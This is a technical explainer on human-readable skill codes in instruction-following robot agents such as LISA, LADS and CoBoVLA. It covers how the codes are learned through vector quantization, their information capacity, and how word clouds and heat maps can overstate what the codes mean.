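# Human-interpretable skill codes as a way to inspect instruction-following robots and agents

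## What a skill code is and what inspecting one requires

An instruction-following agent is a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language and observations such as camera images, and produces actions that move a real robot or a simulated figure. In many agents, one neural network does all of this, with no intermediate step that a person can read. Other agents work in two stages. They first turn the instruction into a short sequence of skill codes, which are symbols from a fixed set that each stand for a behaviour such as closing a drawer. They then carry out those behaviours in order. A person who can read the codes may be able to see what the agent is about to do, find the cause of a failure and correct it.

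### One instruction, two agents

A simulated robot arm stands before a drawer, a faucet and two mugs, and is given the instruction "close the drawer and turn the faucet left." One kind of agent passes the words and the image through a network that outputs a motor command at every time step. If the arm closes the drawer and then pushes a mug, an observer has a video and a long list of motor commands, but these don't show whether the network confused the faucet with the mug or aimed for the faucet and missed.

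*LISA* (Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2022) trains the other kind of agent for this same arm. Code 14 goes with closing the drawer, code 4 with turning the faucet left and code 15 with moving the white mug right. Each code lasts ten time steps and a two-part instruction gets at most 40, so the agent chooses at most four codes per episode. If the instruction is to close the drawer and turn the faucet left, a successful record might be 14, 14, 4, 4. If the arm pushed the mug and the record was 14, 14, 15, 15, an inspector would check the part of the agent that reads the instruction. If the record was 14, 14, 4, 4 and the arm still hit the mug, the fault would more likely be in the part that moves the arm.

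### The parts of the agent

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for every possible action. Imitation learning is the training of a policy from demonstrations instead of from rewards. The most common form is behaviour cloning, which Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Relay Policy Learning*, define as making the demonstrated actions as probable as possible:

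$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $s$ is a situation in it, and $a$ is the action that the demonstrator took there.

Gupta and colleagues split their policy into two levels. A high-level policy sets a subgoal every 30 time steps, and a low-level policy chooses an action at every step with that subgoal as part of its input. Their subgoal is a state of the world for the arm to reach. In an agent with skill codes, an entry from a fixed list takes the place of the subgoal. Garg and colleagues write the two parts as

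$$f: L\times S\to \mathcal{C}, \qquad \pi: S\times \mathcal{C}\to A$$

The skill predictor $f$ takes the instruction (from the set $L$) and the observations (from $S$) and chooses a code. The low-level policy $\pi$ takes the observations and the code and chooses an action (from $A$). The set $\mathcal{C}=\{z^1,\dots,z^K\}$ is the codebook, a list of $K$ vectors that the agent learns along with everything else. The predictor's raw output $\tilde z$ can be any vector at all, and the agent replaces it with the nearest entry in the codebook, an operation known as vector quantization:

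$$z=\arg\min_{z^k\in\mathcal{C}}\lVert \tilde z-z^k\rVert_2$$

The low-level policy receives the vector $z$, while a person reads that vector's position in the codebook, such as 14. For the simulated arm, the codebook has 20 entries of 16 numbers each.

A code's horizon is the number of time steps for which it stays in force. Because a code covers several steps, it works as an option, the reinforcement learning term for an action that extends over time. Options usually have their own stopping rule, but every code in LISA runs for ten steps, and Garg and colleagues leave a learned stopping rule to future work. A change of code therefore may not line up with the end of a behaviour, for example if the drawer takes 13 steps to close.

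The usual instruction-following agent in robotics today is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) argues that most VLAs learn language and control jointly, so people can't tell from a failure whether the model misunderstood the instruction or executed it badly. The paper's own VLA has codes at two levels. A step code stands for one step of an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and consists of six entries from a codebook of 32. An action code stands for a short motion segment of 6 to 192 time steps, such as closing the gripper. The low-level policy, called the actor, never receives the text of the instruction.

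### Three kinds of readable interface

Training produces a skill code as a number, such as 14, with no meaning attached. People name it afterwards from the instructions that go with it and from what the arm does under it. Garg and colleagues run the agent, note the codes that come up in each episode, and count every word of the instruction towards each of those codes, since they cannot tell which words go with which code. They then draw the most frequent words for each code as a word cloud. The words in the cloud for code 14 are about closing the drawer. When an instruction has two parts, however, this method also counts the word "drawer" towards the faucet code. Garg and colleagues concede that the plots are somewhat noisy, so a name found this way is best treated as a hypothesis about the code.

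Other agents express each skill as a phrase, such as "close the drawer", which a low-level policy takes as input. The phrase is easy to understand, but the arm may do something else, such as nudge the drawer and stop. In a third design, the agent writes program text, such as `close(drawer)` followed by `turn(faucet, "left")`. A program can also contain conditions and loops, so a person can check what the agent will do if the drawer is already closed. What `turn` does to the faucet still depends on the controller that implements it.

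Readers have to discover what a learned code means, whereas a phrase or function name already has a meaning, which may be false. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated skill or reason determines the action. Once someone names a learned code, that name may also be unfaithful.

### Inspecting, auditing and correcting

Inspecting a skill code means seeing which skill the agent has chosen, if possible before the robot arm moves. This requires access to the code and a name for the skill that stays accurate whenever the agent uses that code.

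Auditing means checking a record of past choices against what happened. Some results for LISA show why it is still needed alongside inspection. Garg and colleagues present code 4 as "turn faucet left", with pictures of the behaviour. Yet their results table shows that, over ten runs, the agent succeeded at "close drawer" 100 percent of the time and at "turn faucet left" 0 percent of the time. A readable name for a skill does not show that the agent can complete the task. The table also omits the codes that the agent chose in the failed runs, which an auditor would need to tell whether the failures came from a wrong choice or a bad movement.

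Correcting a robot's behavior means changing either the choice of skill code or the skill itself. Changing the choice is easy, because a person only has to set a different code. Garg and colleagues tried something close to this for the instruction "close the drawer and turn the faucet right." They picked the codes themselves from the word clouds and ran code 14 and then code 2 for 20 steps each. They show one run that worked and one in which the arm closed the drawer but pulled it open again while reaching for the faucet. Across their two-part tasks, choosing codes by hand worked less well than using the trained skill predictor. In the failed run, the codes were already the ones a person would want, so choosing different ones would hardly have helped. The low-level policy needed more training or better data, which a person can't provide by reading codes.

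### Four tests of a readable code

A skill code can be "readable" in several senses, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another, so it helps to ask four separate questions about any skill code.

1. Does the code follow the instruction? Code 14 should come up when the instruction calls for a closed drawer, including when the wording is "shut the container", and should stay away when the instruction is about a mug. Correlations between codes and words bear on this.

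2. Does the code determine the behaviour? The direct check is an intervention: someone sets the code to 14 by hand and watches whether the drawer closes. Correlation cannot replace it, because the low-level policy also receives the observations. If the gripper already rests against an open drawer, the image alone may be enough to predict a push, and the code could then be an accurate caption with no influence on the arm.

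3. Does the code match a human category? Suppose that code 14 really stands for "push forward on the left side of the table". In a scene where the drawer is the only thing on the left, it would pass both of the tests above. It would mislead its reader on the day that somebody put a mug there. Checking for this takes labels that people have given to the same stretches of behaviour, and a measure of how well codes and labels agree.

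4. Do people do better with it? Someone who has the codes should predict, diagnose or correct the agent faster or more accurately than someone who has only the video. Only a study with participants can show that.

Garg and colleagues claim "interpretable and controllable behavior" for their skills. "Controllable" means that the codes determine what the arm does, which an intervention can confirm or refute. "Interpretable" is less precise. A heat map of codes against words supports it in the sense of the first question but does not address the last.

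### The test beds

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of simulated environments, and their peculiarities affect what a result can mean.

BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent moves between rooms, opens doors and carries objects. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it in *BabyAI* (2018), with 19 levels of increasing difficulty, an artificial language that is a subset of English, and a hand-written bot as the teacher. One hard instruction requires the agent to fetch two keys, one of them purple, then open a door and collect a yellow ball. The vocabulary is small, so many instructions share the same words, and Garg and colleagues found that several codes therefore correspond to the same words.

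LOReL is the environment with the drawer, the faucet and the two mugs. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) let a simulated Sawyer arm move at random for 50,000 episodes, then gave each episode an instruction that described what had happened. The usual test covers six tasks. Random movements make poor demonstrations, which helps to explain the low success rates of agents that imitate them. Nair and colleagues generated the simulation's instructions automatically from the simulator's state, although Garg and colleagues describe them as crowd-sourced. Crowd workers labelled a separate set of recordings from a real robot. The difference matters for the first test because automatic labels are probably more uniform than people's, which makes it easier for codes to correspond to words.

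Gupta and colleagues introduced Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with multi-stage tasks. Its demonstrations come from people who did things like open cabinet doors, with no particular task in mind. Nobody marked where one behaviour ends and the next begins, so a method that learns skills from these recordings has to find the boundaries itself.

LIBERO-Goal is part of *LIBERO*, a robot benchmark by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023). The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal have the same objects in the same layout and differ only in the goal, and each comes with 50 human demonstrations. Success on LIBERO with the original wording is weak evidence that a policy understands its instructions. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, reached 91.7 percent across the benchmark without training a policy, by finding demonstrations that resemble the current situation and replaying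 their actions. Arora and colleagues cite a very small policy that scores 95.8 percent using a table of 40 task numbers in place of language.

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rewords the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions into 4,092 paraphrases and changes nothing else. "Turn on the stove" becomes "fire up the stove", "turn on the cooktop" or just "the stove is still off". The wording matters because all ten tasks start from the same state, so the agent can identify its task only from the instruction. Success rates fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points for seven VLA configurations trained on the original wording. The gap has not closed since. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a comparison of open robot models, success on the paraphrases ranged from 51 to 82 percent, and the top figure is provisional. One weakness of the set, which Arora and colleagues point out, is that it has only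 ten underlying instructions, so a program might do well by matching each paraphrase to the closest original and passing that to a strong policy. They did not try this.

In 80 to 96 percent of the failures on LIBERO-Para, the arm's path diverged from the path for the right task. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly identified the wrong task rather than performed the right one badly. They had to infer this from the arm's movement because the models they tested, unlike an agent with skill codes, keep no record of the chosen task.

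## How skill codes are learned and what the design guarantees

The training data doesn't label which codebook entry the skill predictor should pick. Each demonstration has one instruction for the whole recording, with nothing to show which part of the movement matches which part of the instruction. Training therefore has to produce the codebook, the rule for choosing from it, and the behaviour under each code. The conclusions a reader can draw from a code depend on how that training works.

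### LISA step by step

LISA's skill predictor receives the instruction and the observations so far. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, turns each word into a vector, and another network does the same for each observation. A transformer, a network that relates the items of a sequence to one another, combines these vectors. Garg and colleagues mask later observations during training because the agent won't have them when it runs. The transformer's output is the raw vector $\tilde z$.

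Next comes the nearest-entry lookup. Three entries of two numbers each are enough to follow the arithmetic. Let the entries be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the predictor output (0.8, 0.3). The squared distances are

$$0.8^2+0.3^2=0.73,\qquad (0.8-1)^2+0.3^2=0.13,\qquad 0.8^2+(0.3-1)^2=1.13$$

The second entry is the closest, so the agent chooses it and the low-level policy receives only (1, 0), not the numbers 0.8 and 0.3.

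The lookup can give two close vectors different codes and two vectors that are farther apart the same code. The vector (0.48, 0.1) has a squared distance of 0.2404 to the first entry and 0.2804 to the second, so the lookup assigns it the first code. For (0.52, 0.1) the two distances swap, and the lookup assigns the second. These vectors are 0.04 apart and get different codes, while (0.52, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.3) are about 0.34 apart and share one. An inspector would need the raw vector as well as the code to tell a clear choice from a near tie.

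The chosen code stays fixed for $H$ steps. During training, the low-level policy predicts each of the demonstrator's actions in those steps from the code and at most the last $H$ recorded observations. The skill predictor then receives the longer history and picks the next code. A LOReL recording lasts 20 steps, so with $H=10$ the predictor chooses a code twice.

The lookup causes a problem for training the predictor. Neural networks learn from gradients, which describe how the error changes when a number changes slightly. If (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.81, 0.3), the agent still chooses (1, 0) and the error stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the predictor would learn nothing.

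LISA handles this problem with the straight-through estimator, which it takes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). That paper introduced the VQ-VAE, a network that compresses its input into codes and reconstructs the input from them. During backpropagation, the estimator skips the lookup by computing the gradient for the chosen entry and copying it unchanged to the raw vector. Suppose the lookup has replaced the raw vector (0.8, 0.3) with the entry (1, 0), and the error would fall if the first number in that entry were a little smaller. Training then lowers the first number in the raw vector, but this has no effect until the number drops below 0.5 and the lookup returns (0, 0) instead. The new code may not be better, because the gradient described a small change to (1, 0), not a jump to another entry. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the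 resulting gradients as biased but still effective.

A further term, the commitment loss, keeps the raw vectors close to the entries they select:

$$\mathcal{L}_{VQ}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}[z]-\tilde z\rVert_2^2$$

The stop-gradient symbol sg means that training treats the entry $z$ as a constant, so only the raw vector moves. For the raw vector (0.8, 0.3), the term equals 0.13, and reducing it pulls the vector towards the entry (1, 0). *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the term keeps the encoder's outputs from drifting too far from the codebook.

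The entries have to move as well, but the copied gradient bypasses them. The original VQ-VAE has a separate codebook loss that pulls each entry towards the vectors that select it. LISA uses the common alternative, a moving average, which *Arch-VQ* (2025) writes out in a form equivalent to this:

$$N_i\leftarrow\gamma N_i+(1-\gamma)\,n_i,\qquad m_i\leftarrow\gamma m_i+(1-\gamma)\sum_{j\to i}\tilde z_j,\qquad z^i=\frac{m_i}{N_i}$$

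Here $n_i$ is the number of vectors in the current batch assigned to entry $i$, and the sum runs over those vectors. LISA sets $\gamma$ to 0.99. If the entry (1, 0) has a running count of 10, and ten new vectors averaging (0.8, 0.3) are assigned to it, the entry moves one percent of the way toward that average, to (0.998, 0.003). Over many batches, each entry settles near the centre of the vectors assigned to it, much as in k-means clustering.

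The whole loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{LISA}=\mathcal{L}_{BC}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{VQ},\qquad \lambda=0.25$$

The behaviour-cloning loss $\mathcal{L}_{BC}$ measures how poorly the agent predicts the demonstrator's actions. It trains the low-level policy directly and the skill predictor through the copied gradient.

### Why the codes should carry the instruction, and how they can fail to

No term in LISA's loss compares codes with words. Garg and colleagues argue that the codes carry the instruction anyway, and they put the argument in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

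$$I(z,l)=H(z)-H(z\mid l)$$

$H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the code, and $H(z\mid l)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the instruction $l$ is known. The researchers argue that the commitment loss keeps $H(z\mid l)$ low. They add no term to keep $H(z)$ high, because codes that help predict many different actions will already be diverse. Their estimates of the mutual information rise during training.

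The argument assumes that the observations in the demonstrations are not enough to predict the actions. If they were, the agent could use a single code for everything. The commitment loss could then fall to zero without raising the behaviour-cloning loss, but $H(z)$ would be zero and the code would carry no information about the instruction.

Codebook collapse, in which the model uses only a few of its codes, is a milder form of this failure. The moving average helps explain why collapse persists. When no vector maps to an entry, $N_i$ and $m_i$ shrink by the same factor, so the entry stays where it is while frequently used entries keep moving with the data. Garg and colleagues saw collapse when they replaced LISA's transformer with a simpler network that chose codes from the state alone instead of the trajectory.

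Ju, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Mutual Information for Language Conditioned Skill Discovery on Imitation Learning*, object that a single encoder from instruction and state to code can't establish a direct connection between codes and language. Their agent, LCSD, adds a decoder that works in the opposite direction. It takes the codes for a whole recording, keeps the first of each unbroken run (14, 14, 4, 4 becomes 14, 4), and reconstructs the instruction from them. Its target is the instruction's vector from CLIP, a pretrained model that relates text to images. A code sequence that fails to identify the instruction therefore raises the loss directly. To counter collapse, Ju and colleagues also reset rarely chosen entries to recent encoder outputs, but only in the first 200 passes through the data.

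### LADS: codes from movement

Jiang, Wang and Lu (2025), in *Discrete Latent Plans via Semantic Skill Abstractions*, saw the same collapse when they reran LISA's published code on LOReL. Updating the quantization routine only partly fixed it. They attribute the collapse to LISA's end-to-end training, in which the predictor must learn to choose codes while their meanings are still changing.

The LADS agent has an extra network, a trajectory encoder, that it needs only for training. The encoder receives the observations and actions of the next $H$ steps of the recording, and the nearest-entry lookup turns its output into a code. The low-level policy then reproduces those actions from the code and the observations. A LADS code therefore begins as a summary of a recorded movement, whereas LISA's predictor chooses a code before the movement, based on the instruction and what has happened so far.

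When the agent runs, the future segment doesn't exist yet, so a skill predictor has to choose the code from the instruction and the history. It gives a probability to each position in the codebook, and training raises the probability of the position that the trajectory encoder selected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}=-\log \pi_h\big(\mathrm{id}(z)\mid \text{history},\,l\big)$$

This term trains the predictor and leaves the codebook alone.

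A predictor that outputs a position in the codebook can represent two valid choices without averaging them, which a predictor that outputs a vector may not be able to do. In LOReL, the instruction "open the drawer and turn the faucet right" is paired with some recordings in which the arm begins with the drawer and others in which it begins with the faucet. Suppose the two are equally common, and that the drawer code is (1, 0) and the faucet code is (0, 1) in the small codebook from before. A predictor that outputs a vector and minimises its squared error learns to output the average, (0.5, 0.5), which is equally far from all three entries. If its output is slightly off, at (0.48, 0.48), the nearest entry is (0, 0), and the arm does something that neither kind of recording contains. A predictor over positions can instead give the drawer and faucet codes a probability of one half each.

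Language also shapes the codebook through a contrastive loss. LADS converts the code sequence of a recording into one vector, $\phi(\mathbf z)$, and its instruction into another, $\psi(l)$. Training then makes matching pairs more similar than mismatched ones from the same batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{align}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\phi(\mathbf z)\cdot\psi(l)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\big(\phi(\mathbf z)\cdot\psi(l')/\tau\big)}+\text{the same term with codes and instructions exchanged}$$

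The sum runs over the true instruction and those of the other recordings, and $\tau$ is a learned scale. If the true instruction scores 2 and a single wrong one scores 0, the fraction is 0.88 and the first term is 0.13. The total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{LADS}=\mathcal{L}_{VQ}+\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\lambda_{align}\,\mathcal{L}_{align}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{VQ}$ in this paper already includes the behaviour-cloning loss.

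The alignment rewards a whole sequence of codes for pointing to an instruction such as "close the drawer and turn the faucet left", but it does not determine which code in that sequence goes with the drawer. Only other recordings that share one of the two parts help link individual codes to individual parts of the instruction. Jiang and colleagues set the alignment weight $\lambda_{align}$ to 0.4 for LOReL with images, 1.0 for Franka Kitchen with numerical states and 0.01 for Franka Kitchen with images. For LOReL with numerical states the weight is zero, so the instructions do not shape the codebook there. They affect only which code the predictor chooses, and any match between codes and words must come from regularities in the movements.

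### CoBoVLA: codes from text and codes from movement

In CoBoVLA, by Arora and colleagues, step codes come only from text and action codes come only from movement. A component called the planner connects the two.

A large language model wrote 27,222 paraphrases of 231 instructions for learning the step codes. Forty of the instructions come from LIBERO, and the other 191 recombine the same actions, objects and places but have no demonstrations. A text encoder fills six slots per sentence, and each slot takes as its code the nearest of 32 shared entries, measured by angle. At each training step, the network receives two paraphrases of one instruction. A decoder must generate the wording of one paraphrase from the six codes of the other, and the network must also predict each paraphrase's codes from the other paraphrase.

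On its own, the agreement requirement would be most easily met by giving every sentence the same codes. The decoder prevents this because it could not distinguish "turn on the stove" from "put the bowl on the plate" if both had the same codes. Arora and colleagues run the decoder by itself for the first 1,000 steps, so that the codes carry some meaning before the agreement requirement applies. They also add a term that favours varied codes within a batch, a penalty for slots that duplicate one another, and a commitment loss.

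The finished robot uses a smaller text encoder, the step coder, instead. The step coder learns to output the codes of the standard wording for each step, even when a sentence contains two steps or names the later one first. This stage uses no camera images.

The action codes solve a problem that LISA and LADS avoid by fixing the horizon, namely where one movement ends and the next begins. Arora and colleagues use the minimum description length principle, which prefers the description of the data that takes the fewest bits in total, counting both the codes and the error that remains. For one way of cutting a demonstration into segments, the cost is

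$$\mathcal{L}(\text{seg})=\sum_j\Big[-\log p(x_j\mid c_j)+\log K+\log D-\log p\big(c_j^{(1)}\mid c_{j-1}^{(1)}\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the movement $x_j$ from its code $c_j$. Each action code has two levels with $K=32$ entries each, where the first level gives the rough movement and the second a correction. The term $\log K$ is the 5 bits needed to encode the correction. The term $\log D$ is the number of bits needed to encode the segment's length, about 7.5 for 187 permitted lengths. The last term is the number of bits needed to encode the rough movement, which is small when that movement usually follows the previous one. If closing the gripper follows a descent half the time, encoding it takes 1 bit. An extra cut therefore adds about 12.5 bits plus the bits for one more rough movement, and is worth making only if the reconstruction error falls by more.

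The method starts with windows of 16 steps, then alternates between finding the best cuts and retraining the codes for eight rounds. The final segments have a median length of 13 steps. Although the method has no rule about the gripper, it places a boundary within three steps of 87 percent of the moments when the gripper opens or closes. The starting window length still matters a lot after eight rounds, which weakens Arora and colleagues' conclusion that the data determine segment length. In their comparison, runs that began with windows of 32 and 64 steps shrank to medians of only 16 and 38, and the run that began with 64 caught only 26 percent of the gripper changes.

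When the robot runs, the planner receives the current step code, two camera images and the robot's own state, and outputs the action codes for the current segment and the two after it. The actor turns these codes, the images and the state into motor commands. The planner doesn't receive the text, and the actor receives neither the text nor the step code.

### How much can pass through the codes

In all three agents, the part that moves the arm receives no words, so the instruction can affect the movement only through the codes. This is why Garg and colleagues call the quantization a bottleneck. They argue that its limited capacity encourages the agent to reuse skills and to split an instruction into parts.

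With $K$ codes and $m$ choices, there are $K^m$ possible sequences, which can carry at most $m\log_2 K$ bits, where one bit distinguishes two cases. LISA on LOReL makes two choices from 20 codes, so there are 400 possible sequences, which can carry at most about 8.6 bits. By comparison, a raw vector of 16 32-bit numbers could hold 512 bits.

| Agent and setting | Codes | Choices | Most that can pass |
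|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, LOReL, 20 steps | 20 | 2 | 8.6 bits |
| LISA, LOReL, 40 steps for two-part tasks | 20 | 4 | 17.3 bits |
| LISA, hardest BabyAI level, 84 steps on average | 50 | 9 | 50.8 bits |
| LADS, LOReL with numerical states, 20 steps | 20 | 4 | 17.3 bits |
| CoBoVLA, one step code | 32 | 6 | 30 bits |

These figures are upper limits. A collapsed codebook carries less information, and with only four working codes, LISA's limit would fall from 8.6 bits to 4. LISA's choice of codes also varies with the scene, so some of that capacity may encode differences unrelated to the instruction.

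Whether a limit is tight depends on the number of instructions. The LOReL test has six tasks in 77 wordings. Telling the tasks apart takes 2.6 bits and telling the wordings apart takes 6.3, so a limit of 8.6 bits would allow every wording its own code sequence, and "close the drawer" and "shut the container" would not have to share one. The limit is tighter for a single code choice. With 20 codes for 77 wordings, at least four wordings must share their first code in any given starting scene, though those four need not mean the same thing.

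CoBoVLA has even more spare capacity. Its 30 bits allow about a billion combinations, and 12 bits would be enough to separate all 4,092 paraphrases in LIBERO-Para. If two wordings receive the same step code, the reason is the training on paraphrase pairs, not the size of the codebook. The action codes don't let more information about the instruction through, because anything they carry about it has already passed through the step code.

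CoBoVLA uses far less than the limit. Each step code for the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions repeats one entry in five slots and has another in the fourth, despite the penalty for duplicate slots. For example, the code for "Put the bowl on top of the cabinet" is 16 16 16 27 16 16. If every step code followed this pattern, there would be 1,024 possibilities, or 10 bits. The pattern also makes the codes easier to read, because the reader needs to learn two numbers per step instead of six.

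### Same codes, same treatment

One property holds by construction. If $o_t$ stands for everything that the low-level policy receives apart from the code, then

$$P(a_t\mid o_t,z_t,l)=\pi(a_t\mid o_t,z_t)$$

Given the skill code and the state, the policy's action probabilities don't depend on the instruction $l$. If "close the drawer" and "shut the container" both yield the code sequence 14, 14, the policy gives every action the same probability under both wordings whenever it is in the same state. This follows from the design, so it needs no experiment to confirm and holds even for a badly trained agent. An inspector who finds that code 14 makes the arm hit a mug in some scene therefore knows that every instruction that produces code 14 in that scene carries the same risk.

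The state has to include all of the policy's inputs, some of which come from earlier time steps. LISA's low-level policy can receive up to ten recent observations. For Franka Kitchen with images, Jiang and colleagues give their low-level policy a window of ten earlier observations and actions, because policies without enough history did poorly. CoBoVLA averages the arm movements that the actor predicted over the last 20 steps, giving older predictions less weight. Just after the action code changes, the newest prediction makes up less than half of that average, so the arm briefly still follows the old code in part.

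The agents also differ in how long the property lasts. CoBoVLA derives its step codes from the text once, so it treats two instructions with the same step codes the same way for the whole episode, whatever happens in it. LISA's predictor uses the instruction again every ten steps, so two instructions may share their first code but have different second codes.

A code can have more than one meaning. In CoBoVLA, entry 13 fills the five repeated slots for both "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the wine bottle on the rack", so it means neither "plate" nor "rack". Entry 27 appears in the object slot for the bowl, but also for "turn on the stove" and "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", which involve no bowl. Training requires only that the ten instructions have different combinations of entries, which they do. An inspector can therefore look up a whole combination more safely than a single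 entry. Action codes have a separate codebook, in which entry 27 closes the gripper.

A code's effect may also depend on the scene. LISA's loss does not prevent code 14 from closing an open drawer in one scene and pushing a mug in another where the drawer is shut. Training would favour this if it helped predict the demonstrators' actions.

The design also doesn't guarantee that a person can name a code. The numbers are arbitrary, since shuffling the codebook would change every label without changing the behaviour. The behaviours may not fit ordinary words either. In LADS, "open drawer" activates codes 2, 3, 6 and 10. When Jiang and colleagues set these codes by hand, codes 2, 6 and 10 moved the gripper towards the drawer by different routes, which have no ready names in English. Code 3 moved it the opposite way, which they guess is the pull after the gripper has grasped the handle. Garg and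 colleagues give a similar reason for the poorer results of choosing LISA's codes by hand. They write that its skills depend on both the language and the trajectory, and that people can interpret only the language part.

Finally, the code alone does not determine the action, because the policy also receives the state. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one kitchen scene, so at the start the images barely distinguish the tasks, and CoBoVLA's actor depends on the codes. Once the gripper holds the wine bottle, the images rule out eight of the ten tasks, and the actor could do much of the rest of the task with little help from the codes. Arora and colleagues also train the actor to work without action codes by blanking them all out in a tenth of the training samples, so that it has to predict the movement from the images and the robot's state alone.

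## Whether codes follow the instruction and determine the behaviour

An instruction can affect the arm only through the codes, but the skill predictor's choice of code may not depend on the instruction, and the low-level policy's actions may not depend on the code. The evidence on both points comes from records of ordinary runs and from experiments in which researchers held the scene fixed or set the codes themselves.

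### Heat maps and word clouds

For LOReL, Garg and colleagues drew a heat map showing how often each of LISA's 20 codes occurred with each word in the test instructions. Only a few cells are bright, indicating frequent pairings, which they take as evidence that particular codes correspond to particular words, and so to particular tasks. They also drew a map with 100 codes for the hardest BabyAI level, where the small vocabulary made it hard to produce clean word clouds.

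Such a map can show two different things, depending on its scaling. If the brightness in each code's column adds up to one, the map shows which words go with that code. A code that came up once, for "turn faucet left", then has just as sharp a column as a code that came up 500 times. If the brightness in each word's row adds up to one, the map shows which codes come up when the instruction contains that word.

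LADS shows the difference. Jiang and colleagues present word clouds in which codes 0, 7, 9 and 11 all stand for "turn faucet left", but their counts of codes per task show that the agent tends to choose only 0 and 9 for that instruction. Codes 7 and 11 are probably rare codes that go with the faucet when they appear. The word clouds are therefore useful for interpreting a given code, but predicting which code an instruction will produce requires the counts per task.

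A more serious weakness is that LISA's maps credit every word of an instruction to every code in the episode. If the agent uses codes 14 and 4 for "close drawer and turn faucet left", both codes receive all six words. The word clouds can tell the codes apart only if other episodes contain one task without the other:

| Test episodes | Words counted for code 14 | Words counted for code 4 |
|---|---|---|
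| The two-part instruction | close 1, drawer 1, and 1, turn 1, faucet 1, left 1 | close 1, drawer 1, and 1, turn 1, faucet 1, left 1 |
| The two-part instruction, "close drawer" and "turn faucet left" | close 2, drawer 2, and 1, turn 1, faucet 1, left 1 | close 1, drawer 1, and 1, turn 2, faucet 2, left 2 |
| "Close drawer" and "turn faucet left" | close 1, drawer 1 | turn 1, faucet 1, left 1 |

The problem gets worse as instructions get longer. A sample instruction for the hardest BabyAI level has 20 words, and in a typical episode at that level the agent has time to choose a code nine times. If all nine codes differ, the episode adds 180 word counts to the map, 20 for each code. But only three or four of the 20 words describe what the agent does under any one code, such as opening a door, so most of the 180 counts are wrong.

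Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by making their word clouds only from single-task instructions, with 50 episodes per instruction. They say that each of the 20 codes stands for roughly one task. Their clouds are therefore better evidence than LISA's that a code follows a particular task, although they can't show which part of the task the code covers.

Neither method accounts for whether the arm succeeded. Garg and colleagues record the codes for every test instruction, and LISA succeeds on the six LOReL tasks 40 percent of the time with images and 67 percent of the time with numerical states, so between a third and three fifths of the episodes behind the map are probably failures. If the agent chose code 4 whenever it was told to turn the faucet left, but missed the faucet every time, the word cloud for code 4 would still consist of the words "turn faucet left", because the cloud records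 the instructions given.

### The same displays in later agents

*SkillDiffuser*, by Liang, Mu and colleagues, keeps LISA's way of choosing codes but replaces the low-level policy. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, uses the code to produce a series of future states for the robot to pass through. A second network then computes the motor commands that lead from each state to the next. The agent receives only images and the instruction.

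Liang and colleagues' heat map covers LOReL's 12 composition instructions, most of which have two parts, such as "open drawer and move black mug right". Each column stands for a code. One column was bright at the start of training, and 11 of the 20 were bright by the end. The paper names some of these skills, such as "pull handle" for code 0. This spread shows that the codebook did not collapse, but it is weaker evidence that each code stands for one skill. With only 12 instructions, a column could look sparse because its code came up for just one of them. The column would then contain only that instruction's words, including the words for both halves. The agent also succeeded in only 25 percent of these episodes.

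"Pull handle" is also ambiguous because LOReL's instructions use "handle" for more than one object. In one of the composition instructions, the handle to pull is the drawer's, but in "rotate handle rightward", which Ju and colleagues quote, "handle" refers to the faucet. When "handle" is the largest word in a word cloud, a reader can't tell from the cloud which object the arm will go to.

SkillDiffuser used 17 codes on LOReL's single-task instructions. Liang and colleagues ran 375 episodes, of which 144 succeeded, and report an average of 1.55 different codes per instruction. Their figures show that this average covers only the successful episodes, of which 64 used one code and 80 used two. More than half of the successes therefore used two codes, even though each instruction described a single task, such as opening the drawer. The two codes may stand for two phases of the task, such as reaching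 for the handle and pulling it. A map of words can't show this, because both codes receive the same words. The average leaves out the 231 failed episodes, which an inspector would most want to understand.

Ju and colleagues made their maps the same way as LISA's. When they trained LISA on LOReL from its published code, the map showed only two codes in use. With two choices per episode, two codes allow four possible sequences, too few to give each of the six tasks its own. They report that their own agent, LCSD, used all 20 codes in the map. Code 19 goes with several wordings of the instruction to turn the faucet right, but code 0 goes with both turning the handle to the right and opening the drawer.

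The match between codes and words is less surprising in LCSD than in LISA, because LCSD's training includes a decoder that has to reconstruct the instruction from the codes. A clear heat map shows that this part of the training worked, but not that the arm does what the words describe. Results from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm operates a drawer, a sliding door and lights, illustrate the difference. LCSD's code 18 goes with "open", "pull", "drawer" and "handle". Ju and colleagues present this as a sign that the agent understands different wordings of one task, but in their table of results, the agent with codes opened the drawer in 13 percent of its attempts.

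### What the mutual-information curves measure

Mutual information could replace the reader's impression of a heat map with a number. Garg and colleagues plotted it during training on the hardest BabyAI level for several codebook sizes and horizons, and it rose in every case. They conclude that the codes encode language and that the agent performs better as mutual information rises.

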